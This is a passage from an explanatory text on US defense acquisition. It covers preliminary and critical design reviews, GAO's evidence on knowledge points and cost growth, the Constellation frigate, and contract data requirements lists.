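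Reviewers record each problem they find as an action item. The sample form in the Space and Missile Systems Center's standard gives each item a control number, a description, one of three criticality classes, a person responsible and a due date. To close the item, that person supplies evidence such as a test report, and a chief engineer and the program office both sign. The two sides review the list at the end of each day. If they reject a proposed action, the minutes give the reason, which makes it harder to ignore an awkward question.

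The government then approves, contingently approves, or disapproves the review. Approval means the contractor completed the review satisfactorily. Contingent approval means the review does not count as accomplished until the contractor completes the resulting action items. Disapproval means the review was seriously inadequate. No result relieves the contractor of its obligations under the contract, and acknowledging a review does not mean the government endorses what people said there. Otherwise, a contractor whose radar came out overweight could argue that the government had approved the design.

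By DAU's exit criteria, a PDR is complete when:

- the allocated baseline is under formal control;
- the technical data are good enough to start detailed design;
- the remaining risks are acceptable and the schedule includes the work to reduce them;
- the cost estimate reflects the design in the baseline;
- the program has completed its corrective action plans for the problems it found.

The PDR normally comes before the award of the development contract and before Milestone B, where the law requires the deciding official to consider it. If two companies are competing, each sets an allocated baseline for its own design. DAU recommends finishing these reviews before the government approves the request for proposals, so that bidders receive a complete technical package. But paying two engineering teams through PDR is expensive, and DAU leaves the timing to the service. If the baseline changes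 a lot after Milestone B, the program can hold a "delta" PDR on the differences.

### The critical design review

At the PDR a cooling unit may exist as a specification, a block diagram and a weight estimate, but by the CDR there should be drawings detailed enough for a workshop to build it. After the CDR the contractor orders materials and starts building prototypes, so changes become much more expensive.

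The systems engineering plan also sets the entry criteria for the critical design review. The main one is that the detailed design is essentially complete, and GAO looks for at least 90 percent of the engineering drawings by this point. The program should also have closed its action items from the PDR. Under the Space and Missile Systems Center's general criteria, the contractor must bring a plan for reducing any high risk it presents, and no such risk may be serious enough to prevent a decision to move forward.

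The contractor supplies product specifications and production drawings for the hardware, and architecture and detailed design documents for the software. Reviewers also get the manufacturing analyses, the test results so far and the documents that crews and mechanics will use. The rules on who attends and who chairs are the same as at the PDR, although manufacturing engineers and suppliers usually have more questions to answer. Subsystem reviews again come first and cover the antenna and the processor separately, so the system review concentrates on whether they fit together and whether the whole radar still meets its requirement.

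In the table, the radar passes its CDR. It has gained 55 kg since the PDR but is still 7.5 percent under its weight limit and 6 percent under its power limit. The cabling weighs 97 kg against a ceiling of 90 kg, so the program has to move 7 kg out of the reserve through a formal change to the allocated baseline. This routine change leaves 23 kg in reserve.

Suppose instead that the final thermal analysis finds that some antenna modules will overheat. The engineers add a second pump and thicker cooling plates, which add 22 kg and 0.4 kW. The radar now weighs 577 kg and needs 28.6 kW, so the margins fall to 3.8 percent in weight and 4.7 percent in power, both below the 5 percent threshold. The cooling unit is also 20 kg over its ceiling, and covering that would leave only 3 kg in reserve, with all the testing still to come. The radar fails its CDR unless the engineers save weight and power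 elsewhere.

An interface mismatch would also cause the design to fail the review. If the antenna drawings put the mounting bolts 40 mm from the holes in the aircraft manufacturer's drawings, the radar won't fit, even if both sets of drawings are complete and correct by their own specifications.

A successful critical design review confirms that the design is stable, that engineers expect it to meet the performance requirements and that it is on track for its cost goals. The contractor can then start fabrication. The initial product baseline takes effect, and major changes to it need the program manager's approval.

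### The assessment that goes to the decision maker

The research and engineering office writes the assessment of each PDR and CDR for the largest programs, which DoD calls ACAT ID. For the other major programs, ACAT IB and IC, the services make the milestone decisions and write the assessments.

The Department of the Air Force's *Independent Technical Assessment Guidebook* (2022) gives the department's procedure for assessing a preliminary design review (PDR). At the center that develops the weapon, the engineering office assembles a team from outside the program office. The team attends the review and fills in a standard template on technical risks and the state of the baseline. The program manager sees the draft but does not sign it. The center's engineering director signs the assessment, which goes to the program manager, the executive above the program manager and Air Force headquarters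 within 30 days of the review. The program manager then includes it in the Milestone B package.

This arrangement is more independent than an earlier one. Inside Defense's *Review Tweak* describes a memo in which Frank Kendall, then a senior Pentagon acquisition official, ended the requirement for program managers to report on their own CDRs. Instead, the Pentagon's systems engineering office would attend the reviews and write a brief assessment. Kendall presented the change as more efficient, but it also stopped program managers from assessing their own programs. The Air Force version is only partly independent because the engineering office works at the same center as the program.

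For a PDR, the assessors first look at how well the program ran the review: who took part, whether the program met its criteria and which action items are still open. They then look at the schedule, the risks, the prototype results and the design's ability to meet its most important performance requirements. The first part is easy to overlook but probably matters a lot, because an official can't tell from a statement that "the PDR is complete" whether the cooling specialists took part.

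The official receives the PDR assessment shortly before Milestone B, in time for it to affect the decision. The CDR assessment arrives between milestones, when the next scheduled decision, Milestone C, may be years away. The contractor will be building prototypes in the meantime. A bad CDR assessment could lead the official to reopen the Milestone B approval, but someone has to start that process. Before Milestone C, the official gets another independent assessment, the technical risk assessment that Instruction 5000.88 requires before a program enters production.

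### Holding a review before the work is ready

Both DAU and the Space and Missile Systems Center want technical reviews to be event-driven: a program holds the review when the design meets the entry criteria and moves the planned date if it doesn't. If the review comes too early, the design isn't defined well enough to examine, and if it comes too late, the program may already have made commitments based on a mistake.

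Programs are under a lot of pressure to hold a design review on schedule, because they have told Congress and their own leadership when it will happen and dozens of people have booked travel. Contracts also often tie payments to the completion of a review. The Defense Acquisition University (DAU) acknowledges that this gives some participants a strong incentive to call the review complete as soon as possible.

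Suppose the radar's CDR is due on June 30, the contractor earns an $8 million fee for completing it, and in May the thermal analysis is running two months late. If the program holds the review anyway, the cooling engineers present a design they haven't finished. The reviewers have no finished analysis to check, so they write an action item to complete it. Action items normally correct defects in finished work, but in a ceremonial review like this one they take the place of the work. The chair closes the review, the contractor collects its fee, and the master schedule shows the CDR as done. All of this follows the procedure, but no one has examined the riskiest part of the radar.

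Waiting isn't always the right choice, however. Suppose a two-month delay would leave 60 engineers short of useful work, at a cost of $20,000 each per month, or $2.4 million in total. If the program goes ahead and the analysis turns out badly, scrapped parts and redesign will cost $12 million. Going ahead is cheaper on average if the chance of a bad result is below 20 percent. An experienced engineer who put the chance at 10 percent could reasonably recommend taking the risk.

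Nobody can estimate that chance well without the missing analysis, and the people who want to go ahead often don't bear the loss. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays most or all of the $12 million, while the contractor gets its fee on June 30 either way. A program that wants to take the risk can do so openly by recording that the cooling unit has not passed its review, keeping the approval contingent and withholding the payment until the unit passes.

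A program can also review the parts separately. The antenna, processor and power supply could have their CDRs in June, followed by the cooling unit's CDR and the system review in September. DAU allows this but warns that a problem in a later review may reopen a design that people thought was finished. If the contractor has already started building the antenna, a change to thicker cooling plates could force it to scrap some of what it has built.

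Engineers can cite entry criteria agreed years earlier to argue for delaying a review when a manager wants to keep the date. The criteria offer little protection on their own, because the program office can change its plan, and the program manager may chair the review and judge whether the program has met them. An independent team that reports to someone else and has no fee or schedule at stake probably helps more.

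### MIL-STD-1521 and its successors

The names and order of these reviews go back to the early 1970s, when the Air Force set out joint requirements for the government and its contractors, including a PDR, a CDR and the two configuration audits. The requirements became MIL-STD-1521, a military standard that a program could write into a contract. The last full version, 1521B, dates from June 1985.

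The standard disappeared during the acquisition reforms of the mid-1990s, when DoD was cutting back its military standards in favor of commercial practice. The cancellation notice, catalogued as the US Air Force's *Technical Reviews and Audits for Systems, Equipments, and Computer Software* (1996), moved the two configuration audits into another standard and canceled everything else without replacement. (The catalog's 1996 date is probably an error, because Standards.ie's *Technical Reviews and Audits for Systems, Equipments, and Computer Software* (1985) gives the withdrawal date as April 10, 1995.)

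Programs kept holding PDRs and CDRs but no longer had a common document setting out what a contractor had to show at one. In 2011, 16 years after MIL-STD-1521B was cancelled, someone starting a new program asked on a forum for acquisition staff which approved Pentagon document could supply entry and exit criteria in its place (ACC, *What document replaces MIL-STD-1521B for important requirements?*).

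The Air Force's space buyers had already updated 1521B in a 2009 standard based on a text from the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the government on space programs. The standard replaced the older approach with explicit acceptance criteria and requires the contractor to show with objective evidence that it has met them.

Defense programs regained a common standard for technical reviews and audits in December 2014, when IEEE, the professional society for electrical and electronics engineers, approved IEEE 15288.2 (IEEE, 2014). DoD adopted it, and international standards bodies reissued it in 2019 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-8. The standard defines entry, exit and success criteria for each review, and the buyer and supplier use it to agree on what each one will cover. IEEE approved a project to revise it in February 2024.

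By default, the new standard has less force than 1521B had on a contract that included it. DAU describes it as an optional resource for program offices. Instruction 5000.88 requires a program to hold a PDR, but the program's own plan sets the criteria for passing, and these bind the contractor only if the program office writes them into the contract. This flexibility lets a small program avoid checks meant for a nuclear submarine, but it also lets a weak program office set weak criteria. An outsider who reads that a program "passed CDR" therefore has to find out what the criteria were.

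### Software that keeps changing

PDR and CDR suit hardware because at some point the drawings are finished and the factory starts work. Software has no such point, and Instruction 5000.88 encourages program managers to consider iterative development, in which a team releases a small usable version, gets user feedback and builds the next. By the time reviewers have read the design documents for one version, the team may be two versions ahead.

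Reviewers can still examine the decisions that will affect every later version. About 15 of DAU's criteria for a PDR concern software, and most of them cover the architecture, the interfaces, the development process, and the plan for which capabilities each increment will deliver. Under the Space and Missile Systems Center's standard, the software design at the CDR must be complete only "to the extent specified" in the development plan. A program building software in ten increments might therefore finish the detailed design of only the first four by its CDR.

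This can catch a serious problem early. Suppose the fourth increment of the radar's software uses 45 percent of the signal processor's capacity, each new increment adds about 5 percentage points, and the plan allows a maximum of 70 percent. The current software runs well, but the tenth increment would need 75 percent. At the CDR, the program can still choose a larger processor. Six months later, switching would be a major change to the product baseline, and the design would have to accommodate more weight, power use and heat.

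Reviewers can't tell how the tenth software increment will behave, however, because nobody has written it yet, so the program depends on testing each release. The Space and Missile Systems Center's standard partly fills this gap by adding a review of software requirements and architecture, which programs typically repeat for each build. But a team that releases every few weeks would struggle to hold a formal meeting for each release.

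Continuous data may work better between reviews. Instruction 5000.88 suggests, but does not require, that programs collect software measures automatically and give the program office, the acquisition executive and the Pentagon's engineering staff read-only access to them. An engineer in the Pentagon could then watch the processor load rise from 45 to 50 percent without waiting for a briefing. The program manager must also give the Pentagon access to the relevant digital models of the system. According to DAU, shared digital models don't change which reviews a program needs, but they can greatly change how people conduct them. An independent reviewer could check the radar's weight in the model a month before the CDR instead of reading it off a slide at the review.

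## What the evidence says about reviews, cost and schedule

Design reviews take time, so the case for them depends partly on whether programs that finish the work before a review end up cheaper and faster. Since 2018, GAO has published comparisons that strongly favor those programs. But the comparisons cover few programs, and outside researchers who reanalyzed GAO's data found weaker results and, in one case, the opposite.

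### Knowledge points and the drawings benchmark

GAO judges a program at three knowledge points: the start of development (Milestone B), the critical design review (CDR) and the start of production. By each point, the program should have demonstrated certain things before it spends more. GAO looks for eight practices across the three points.

| Knowledge point | What the program should know | Practices GAO looks for |
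|---|---|---|
| 1. Start of development | Technology, time and money match what the customer needs | Demonstrate critical technologies in nearly final form in a relevant environment; demonstrate them in final form in a realistic environment; complete the PDR |
| 2. CDR | The design is stable and performs as expected | Release at least 90 percent of design drawings to manufacturing; test an integrated prototype of the whole system |
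| 3. Start of production | The factory can meet its cost, schedule and quality targets | Bring critical manufacturing processes under statistical control; demonstrate them on a pilot line; test a production-representative prototype in its intended environment |

(A process is under statistical control when its results vary only within predictable limits from one part to the next.)

GAO's 2022 rationale for the sequence is that early gaps in knowledge carry into later stages. For example, a missile program that starts development with an unproven engine has to fix the engine while designing the airframe around it. Officials then have to decide about production on weaker evidence, just as costs rise.

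The drawings benchmark comes from GAO's *Best Practices* (2002), which studied how leading commercial companies develop products. GAO recommended that DoD require 90 percent of the drawings before a program moved from integrating its system to demonstrating it. In May 2003, DoD revised its policy to add a design readiness review, which listed completed drawings as evidence officials could use but did not require them. GAO still recorded the recommendation as implemented.

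Much of the benchmark's appeal is that it is easy to check. If the surveillance radar needs 2,000 drawings, its engineers should have released 1,800 to the factory by the CDR. But if they later discover that the radar needs 2,400 drawings, those 1,800 were only 75 percent of the design. The count also includes drawings that the engineers will have to redo.

GAO found in its 2018 assessment that fewer than half of the programs that had held their critical design review (CDR) in earlier years had met the benchmark of releasing 90 percent of their drawings by that review. Three of the four programs that held a CDR during the assessment period met the benchmark, but none of the four had tested an integrated prototype.

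### What GAO compared

For its first statistical analysis, in 2018, GAO took 15 programs that had reached production. For each practice, it compared the average cost and schedule growth of the programs that had completed it with the average for those that had not, using a 95 percent confidence level. Three practices went with better results:

- demonstrating critical technologies in nearly final form, in a relevant environment, before development;
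- completing the PDR before development;
- releasing at least 90 percent of the drawings by the CDR.

In an analysis that GAO called exploratory, programs that had completed some or all of three practices had cost increases 56 to 63 percentage points lower than the others. A year later, GAO expanded the analysis to 17 programs and reported the same three practices.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) gave separate figures for each practice with a statistically significant result.

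| Practice | Unit cost growth, with and without the practice | Schedule growth, with and without the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the PDR before development | −13.1% and 33.6% | 11.6% and 46.3% |
| Release 90 percent of drawings by the CDR | −5.5% and 45.1% | 10.3% and 50.3% |
| Test an integrated prototype by the CDR | No significant result listed | 13.3% and 43.2% |

GAO's summary gives the drawings figure as growth of 5.5 percent, but the 50.6-point difference it reports is correct only if costs fell by 5.5 percent. The table here therefore gives the figure as −5.5 percent, on the assumption that the minus sign was left out. The list of practices also changed, losing mature technology, which had been significant in 2018 and 2019, and gaining prototype testing.

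People now quote lower figures. Defense One's *More Reality Checks Could Help Keep DOD Programs on Time and Budget*, an article about GAO's 2022 assessment, reports that practices such as completing a PDR before starting a program can save 36 percent on cost growth and 31 percent on schedule growth. The article gives no sample size or method, and "36 percent" could mean 36 percentage points or 36 percent of the overrun. If programs without the practice overrun by 45 percent, the first would leave an overrun of 9 percent and the second about 29 percent.

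The estimated benefit has shrunk with each publication, from around 60 percentage points to around 50 and then to 36, assuming the 36 is also in percentage points, as GAO's earlier figures were. The measures may not be identical, but the largest estimate came from the smallest sample, and such estimates often shrink as data accumulate. The later figures are probably more accurate.

### Reasons to doubt the size of the effect

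With 15 programs, a single one with extreme cost growth can greatly change an average. The estimated cost of SBIRS, a missile-warning satellite program, rose 297 percent over a decade of GAO reports, from $4.7 billion to $18.8 billion. One such program in a group of ten adds about 30 percentage points to the group's average cost growth.

Some of GAO's significant results could also be due to chance, because eight practices and two outcomes make 16 possible comparisons. If no practice had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 56 percent chance of at least one significant result at the 95 percent level. Chance alone is unlikely to explain all five significant results of 2020, since it would produce fewer than one on average. But the comparisons are far from independent, because the same programs appear in all of them and a program that finishes its PDR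 early probably finishes its drawings early too.

The more serious problem is that nobody assigned programs at random to finish their reviews. A program that adapts an existing truck can both complete its drawings on time and stay within budget because trucks are well understood. GAO found that 21 percent of the programs in DoD's 2008 portfolio were on track with their original cost and schedule goals, but these programs accounted for just under 9 percent of the portfolio's money. They were also much newer than the rest and had shorter development cycles. So small, quick programs do better anyway, and they may also find it easier to have everything ready for a review.

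Differences in program age can mislead in the same way. In 2018 GAO reported that programs started since DoD's 2010 reforms had cut their combined cost estimates by $5.6 billion in a year, while estimates for older programs had risen by $60.3 billion. This was weak evidence that the reforms had worked because, as GAO warned, most cost growth comes after production starts and few of the newer programs had reached that stage. By the 2019 assessment, the newer programs' costs were growing too.

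Cost growth is the difference between what a program costs and its initial estimate, so a review can reduce it just by making the estimate more accurate. For example, two programs might each end up spending $1.3 billion on the same radar. One completes its PDR first, learns that the cooling unit needs a redesign and sets its baseline at $1.25 billion, so its cost grows by 4 percent. The other sets its baseline at $1 billion before anyone has looked closely at the design, and its cost grows by 30 percent. In a comparison like GAO's, the difference of 26 percentage points would count as a benefit of the review, although the review saved no money.

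A better estimate is still valuable because an official who sees $1.25 billion at Milestone B can buy fewer radars, relax a requirement or decline to start the program. None of those choices shows up as lower cost growth. But GAO's figures could come partly or even mostly from more realistic baselines, so they are not enough to conclude that reviews make weapons cheaper.

### Two other readings of GAO's data

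*Defense Acquisition Best Practices* (Heard, 2022), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, tested GAO's claims on 34 major programs from GAO's 2021 assessment. Heard picked programs at similar stages to reduce the effect of age. The thesis examined two practices, mature technology (readiness level 7) at Milestone B and 90 percent of drawings at the CDR. For each, it compared quantity, unit cost, development cost, procurement cost and schedule. It could not test the third knowledge point because no program had met it.

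One of the ten tests reached significance. Programs that had released their drawings by the CDR had less schedule growth (p = 0.027). If releasing the drawings made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about 3 times in 100. But if none of the relationships tested were real, ten independent tests would still produce at least one result that strong about 24 percent of the time. Neither practice was significantly related to any measure of cost. Heard's abstract nevertheless describes a "clear link" between GAO's approach and program performance, which is more than the results support.

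The thesis does not refute GAO either. Only 10 programs met the drawings benchmark, so Heard's analysis could easily have missed a real effect on cost. Heard's programs were also in the early stages of development or production, before much of the cost growth usually appears, whereas GAO's 2018 analysis used only programs already in production. Heard also did not separately test the PDR, the practice for which GAO found some of its largest differences.

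*A Mixed-Method Analysis of Schedule and Cost Growth in Defense Acquisition Programs* (Hans, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2021) followed 19 programs through GAO's reports from 2003 to 2017. Among the 17 programs with usable data, those with more mature technology at the start of development had higher cost growth (p = 0.0005), the opposite of what the researchers expected.

The type of program explains much of the link between mature technology and higher cost growth, so the link doesn't show that mature technology raises costs. Satellite programs started with some of the most mature technologies and had the highest cost growth, probably because nobody can fully test a satellite in space before launch. All 14 critical technologies in AEHF, a communications satellite program, were mature, but the program's estimated cost still doubled to $12.9 billion after trouble integrating and testing them.

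Their outcome measure is also flawed because it uses total program cost without adjusting for quantity. The estimated total cost of the Excalibur artillery shell fell from $5.1 billion to $1.9 billion after DoD cut its order by 90 percent, but the cost per shell rose almost fourfold, from about $66,000 to about $259,000. GAO's 2020 comparison avoids this error by using unit cost, although cutting an order also raises unit cost, as with the halved missile order.

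One case in the dataset does support the drawings benchmark. The LHA 6 amphibious ship entered development with mature technology but only 65 percent of its drawings, and the immature design led to heavy rework during construction. The program's cost almost tripled, although part of the increase came from buying three ships instead of one.

The evidence is stronger for finishing the design before the CDR than for any other practice. GAO found an effect in each of its analyses, Heard found an effect on schedule, and reduced rework is a plausible mechanism. An early PDR plausibly helps too, but only GAO's comparisons support this. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the size of either effect.

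### The Constellation frigate

The Navy planned to buy 20 Constellation-class frigates, small warships meant to add to the fleet more cheaply than destroyers. In 2018, GAO recorded that the program did not plan to complete all its systems engineering reviews by the start of development, planned for 2020. The same was true of 6 of the 12 future programs on GAO's list.

The Navy then exercised contract options worth more than $3.4 billion to build six ships before it had completed the frigate's basic and functional design, according to GAO. Basic and functional design settle the hull's shape, the layout of compartments, and the routes of the main power, water and other systems. GAO said that ordering ships before finishing this work was contrary to leading shipbuilding practice.

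A late design change is particularly expensive on a ship. Moving a cooling pipe on a drawing takes engineers some time, but if the yard has already built that section of the hull, workers may have to cut through finished steel, move cables that other teams have installed, and inspect everything again. With six ships on order, the Navy also risked repeating a mistake on several hulls.

Work on the frigate went more slowly than expected for several years, and its costs remained uncertain. In November 2025 the Navy announced that it was terminating four of the six ships. It used a contract clause that lets the government stop work in its own interest, even if the shipbuilder has not defaulted. The other two ships are still under construction, but senior Navy officials told GAO that they are also under review, including what capability, if any, they will provide. The Navy now plans a different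 frigate, the FF(X), which will be its third attempt at a viable small warship.

The Navy's spending decisions were no longer tied to progress on the design. Each option gave the Navy the right to order more ships at agreed terms, so it could have waited until the design was finished before ordering. Even an accurate review of an unfinished design changes nothing if the order goes ahead regardless.

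One reason not to wait was that a shipyard with no work loses welders and designers it may not get back. GAO acknowledges that DoD often awards large contracts quickly in the name of preserving its industrial base. GAO also points to a less respectable reason for haste. A program that doesn't commit its money soon can lose it to another program. Still, ordering fewer ships at first would have kept some people at work with much less money at risk, since the options for the six ships averaged more than $560 million each.

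The frigate is one case, and GAO chose it as an example of waste, so it can't show how often early orders end this way. The Navy might also have finished the design first and then decided it didn't want the ship at that price. Sentinel, which is on the same 2018 list, planned to complete all its reviews before development, but it later had a critical cost breach anyway.

### Programs outside the milestones

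Congress created the middle tier of acquisition in 2015 as a faster pathway for prototyping and fielding that bypasses Milestones A, B and C. A rapid prototyping program has five years to field a prototype that works in an operational environment and leaves troops with something usable. A rapid fielding program has six months to begin production and five years to finish fielding. Both kinds of program are exempt from DoD's traditional requirements process, but the largest need written approval from a senior Pentagon official to use the pathway.

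The middle tier has grown quickly. GAO reviewed 13 of its programs in 2020, with planned spending of $19.5 billion, and 19 in 2022, with $31.2 billion. This July GAO counted 23 of the most expensive, with at least $49 billion. (The totals are in dollars of different years, so part of the increase is inflation.)

The milestones don't appear to be the main thing slowing programs down, because middle-tier programs skip them and still struggle to deliver quickly. Of 40 programs, 18 entered the middle tier with immature technology, and GAO found that seven of eight programs still on the pathway have technologies that need further development. Programs it reviewed are finishing their time on the pathway without delivering anything that troops can use.

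The Air Force planned three booster tests of its air-launched hypersonic missile, ARRW, for fiscal year 2021. Two attempts at the first test failed, and another test failed soon afterward. The failures delayed completion by 11 months and used up all the slack in the five-year schedule. Congress declined the Air Force's request for money to buy 12 missiles and paid for more testing instead, so the test failures served the purpose of a milestone review in this case.

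The Army also used the middle tier for IVAS, its augmented-reality headset. The Army made nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, which fell short of what soldiers needed. Most will go into storage, and the Army plans to start again with a new prototyping program.

This isn't a fair test of milestones, because DoD deliberately sends uncertain technology down the middle tier. Engineers build prototypes to find out whether something works, and some failures are expected. But the results suggest that the problem Milestone B was meant to catch persists when the check is removed. GAO's recommendation this year on mature technology would restore a version of the first knowledge point to a pathway that Congress designed to be quick.

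Traditional programs are also slow. In 2018 GAO put the average time for a major program to deliver a first capability at 123 months, just over ten years. The average is now above 12 years, though for a different set of programs. The delays to interim events that GAO found this year will probably push it higher. Suppose a program planned its CDR for 2026 and its first delivery for 2031. If the CDR slips to 2028 and the delivery date doesn't change, the program has three years for work it expected to take five. Comparing the two dates therefore gives useful warning of a late delivery, even if the review itself achieves little.

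### From linear stages to iterative development

Since 2022 GAO has put less weight on its knowledge points and more on what it calls iterative development. In the linear approach, a program fixes its requirements at the start and develops hardware and software separately through a series of milestones, and managers measure progress against an early cost, schedule and performance baseline. In the iterative approach, a team first builds a minimum viable product, the simplest version that is useful enough to put into service, and changes the requirements as it learns what works. Managers regularly ask whether the results justify further investment.

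A linear program for the surveillance radar would set the range at 300 km and spend years reaching it. An iterative one might field a 250 km radar, let crews use it, and then decide whether they need the other 50 km more than, say, better resistance to jamming.

GAO sharply criticized the linear approach in June, writing that programs pass early milestone reviews with incomplete knowledge and optimistic assumptions, relying on "paperwork and promises" instead of the performance of an actual product. One of its examples is OCX, a GPS satellite ground control system that the Space Force terminated in April 2026 after more than 13 years and over $7 billion of development.

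The criticism does not seem to extend to PDRs and CDRs, although reviewers at both spend much of their time on documents, because the companies GAO holds up as models check their work more often than DoD does. They reassess the business case for each product at least every six months, covering user needs, the product's definition, its value to the company and its schedule. They drop immature technologies early and hold back the largest sums until they have validated a design for the first usable version. They then freeze that version's hardware design before production and leave many later improvements to software. Freezing the hardware design is close to a CDR for a smaller product. The Navy ordered its frigates too soon by these standards as well.

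The iterative approach weakens the case for fixing requirements early but leaves the case for reviews mostly intact. Reviewers ask whether the product is worth more money instead of whether the design meets the original requirement, and they rely on working prototypes where possible. That fits GAO's 2020 finding that programs that tested an integrated prototype by the critical design review had less schedule growth. It also fits a June 2015 finding, which GAO later summarized, that cost and schedule growth often has more to do with a lack of systems engineering than with unplanned changes in requirements. If so, a program can let requirements change as long as engineers keep checking the consequences.

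The evidence for iterative development is weaker than GAO's confidence in it suggests. GAO chose the 14 companies it studied for their rankings, awards, innovation and financial success, so the study can't be used to tell how many companies worked the same way and failed. GAO's 2002 study of leading companies, the origin of the drawings benchmark, has the same problem. DoD's own experience doesn't settle the question, because few weapon programs have adopted a minimum viable product and nearly all of GAO's recommendations on the subject remain unimplemented. In December 2025 Congress required the new portfolio executives to use iterative cycles, and GAO said in June that it was too soon to see results from the reforms.

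The approach also suits some weapons badly. A team can release a basic version of a radar's software and improve it every few months, but a submarine's hull has to survive its first deep dive, and replacing it later would amount to building a new submarine. For systems like that, a program can refine designs only in simulation and on prototypes of individual parts, and somebody still has to decide that the design is finished before the yard cuts steel.

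## Contract data deliverables and monthly cost reports

Before a design review, the contractor has to give the government only the documents that the contract lists. If the Air Force wants a thermal analysis of its surveillance radar 45 days before the preliminary design review, the program office has to write that into the contract, preferably before companies bid.

### How a document becomes an obligation

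A program office orders a document in three steps. First, the statement of work sets a task, such as analyzing the cooling of the antenna. The company produces information by doing the task, but the task alone doesn't oblige it to deliver that information. Second, a data item description sets the content and format of one kind of document. Third, the contract data requirements list (CDRL), which officials fill in on DD Form 1423, orders the document. According to DAU's *Contract Data Requirements List (CDRL) DD Form 1423*, the completed form makes formal delivery a contractual obligation. The due date can depend on an event, such as the PDR, or on the calendar, as with a monthly report.

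If the contract omits the task, the company can argue that it wasn't paid to do the analysis. If it omits the description, the company can deliver two pages where the engineers expected 200. If it omits the CDRL entry, the company can keep the analysis on its own server instead of delivering it.

The Department of Defense's *Acquisition and Management of Contractor-Prepared Data* (DoD Manual 5010.12, 2025) sets the rules for contract data deliverables. It advises programs to use approved descriptions from DoD's ASSIST database and to write a new one only if none fits. It also advises the program's data manager to ask every office involved what data it needs, at least six months before the request for proposals goes out.

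### A form for the radar's PDR

The radar's PDR package needs several entries because each entry may cite only one data item description. The example entry below orders the system design description, which explains how the radar's parts will work together to meet the requirement. Its blocks follow the instructions on the Department of Defense's form, *Contract Data Requirements List* (2024), and its contents are invented.

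| Block | What it asks for | Entry for the radar |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | Contract line item; exhibit | 0003; Exhibit A |
| C | Category | Other (design review data) |
| D | System | Surveillance radar |
| E, F | Contract number; contractor | Blank until the government awards the contract |
| G–J | Preparer and approver of the form, with dates and signatures | Data manager; program manager |
| 1 | Data item number | A001 |
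| 2, 3 | Title; subtitle | System design description; PDR version |
| 4 | Data item description | The number of one approved description |
| 5 | Task that creates the data | Statement of work, paragraph 3.4 |
| 6 | Office that judges whether the document is adequate | The program's chief engineer |
| 7 | Inspection and acceptance | Both at the program office |
| 8 | Approval code | A (the government must approve a draft) |
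| 9 | Distribution statement | Required; release only to DoD and its US contractors |
| 10 | Frequency | Once, with revisions |
| 11 | As-of date | 60 days before the PDR |
| 12 | First submission | Draft 45 days before the PDR |
| 13 | Later submissions | Final version 15 days before the PDR |
| 14 | Recipients | Program office, independent review team and test organization: one draft and one final copy each; cost analysts: one final copy |
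| 15 | Total copies | 3 drafts, 4 finals |
| 16 | Remarks | Omit the description's section on training; government comments due 15 days after the draft |
| 17 | Price group | II |
| 18 | Estimated price | $60,000 |

The dates in Blocks 11 to 13 are counted back from the PDR, so they move if the program postpones the review. The program office can use Block 16 to trim a standard description to what it needs. The contractor fills in the last two blocks.

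### Why every item costs money

The price in Block 18 covers only the extra cost of supplying the document, beyond what the company would have spent anyway. The form sorts documents into four groups:

| Group | Kind of document | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| I | The company doesn't need it for its own work | Preparing, copying and delivering it |
| II | The company needs it but must do more work to meet the government's requirements | The additional work, copying and delivery |
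| III | The company makes it for its own use and can send it largely unchanged | Copying and delivery |
| IV | The company produces it routinely and can supply it with minimal effort | Normally nothing |

Suppose the radar's engineers would spend $300,000 on a design description for their own use, and following the government's outline adds 400 hours of work at $150 an hour. The document belongs in Group II, and its price is $60,000, the cost of the added work.

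The Navy's A-12 attack aircraft, discussed later in this section, had more than 2,700 data requirements, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation*. At an average price of $20,000, that many would cost $54 million. Writing the documents also often takes up the time of the engineers who know the design best. So the manual tells program managers not to order every possible document "just in case", although nobody knows in advance which analysis will matter.

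### Late and rejected documents

When a document arrives, the government logs it, checks that it contains what the CDRL and the contract require, and tells the contracting officer whether to accept or reject it. A complete and accurate description of a radar that will overheat passes this check, so the reviewers at the PDR have to raise the overheating problem.

If the draft arrives 25 days before the PDR instead of 45, the program can shorten the time for comments or postpone the review. Rejecting an inadequate document has a similar effect, since the company has to correct and resubmit it. Defense contracts have long carried a standard clause that allows the contracting officer to withhold up to 10 percent of the contract price until the government accepts late or deficient technical data. On a $1 billion contract, the officer could withhold up to $100 million over a document priced at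 $60,000. An officer would probably hesitate to withhold that much for one late item, although a contract can set a smaller amount.

### Receiving data and having rights in it

The Air Force may have a complete set of drawings but not be allowed to give them to another manufacturer. The contractor normally owns its technical data, and the government gets a license whose breadth depends mostly on who paid for development.

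- With unlimited rights, the government can use the data for any purpose and let others do so. This is the usual result when the government paid for all of the development.
- With government purpose rights, it can share the data with other companies for government work but not for commercial use. These rights usually follow from mixed funding.
- With limited rights, or restricted rights in the case of software, it can mostly use the data only internally. These apply when the company paid for the development itself.

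Suppose the government paid to develop the radar's antenna, but the company developed the transmitter modules with its own money. The Air Force can ask other firms to bid on building the antenna, but it has to buy the modules from the original company or negotiate a broader license. The price in Block 18 doesn't include payment for the broader license.

A license is also of little use if the government never receives the data. The Air Force may have unlimited rights in the antenna drawings but no copy of them if nobody listed them on the CDRL. A company that wants to restrict its data has to list the restrictions before delivery, mark the documents accordingly and justify the markings if the government asks.

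### What the 2025 manual changed

DoD issued the new manual on November 21, 2025. It replaced the Department of Defense's *DoD 5010.12-M* (1993), last amended in 2018. The basic method of task, description and CDRL entry is the same, and so is the aim of ordering the minimum. But the new manual also:

- covers agreements outside the normal procurement regulations, such as the "other transaction" agreements that DoD often uses for prototypes, although its detailed guidance is optional for them;
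- gives procedures for acquiring rights along with data, whereas the 1993 manual left a full treatment of rights to the procurement regulations;
- tells program managers to decide, for each requirement, whether they need delivery or only access, such as a login to the company's database;
- favors priced options and escrow for data that a program might need later, ahead of the deferred ordering and deferred delivery that the 1993 manual already described.

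(In an escrow agreement, the company's data becomes available to the government only if a specified event occurs, such as the company going out of business.)

Access is often cheaper and easier than delivery, and it suits software teams that change their files every day. But according to the manual, the company controls the connection, which normally ends with the contract, and the usual rules on inspection and markings apply only to formal deliveries. As a compromise, the company can deliver data into its own repository. The manual recommends that the government control that part of the repository, so that the company cannot alter or remove what it has delivered.

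### Planned value, earned value and actual cost

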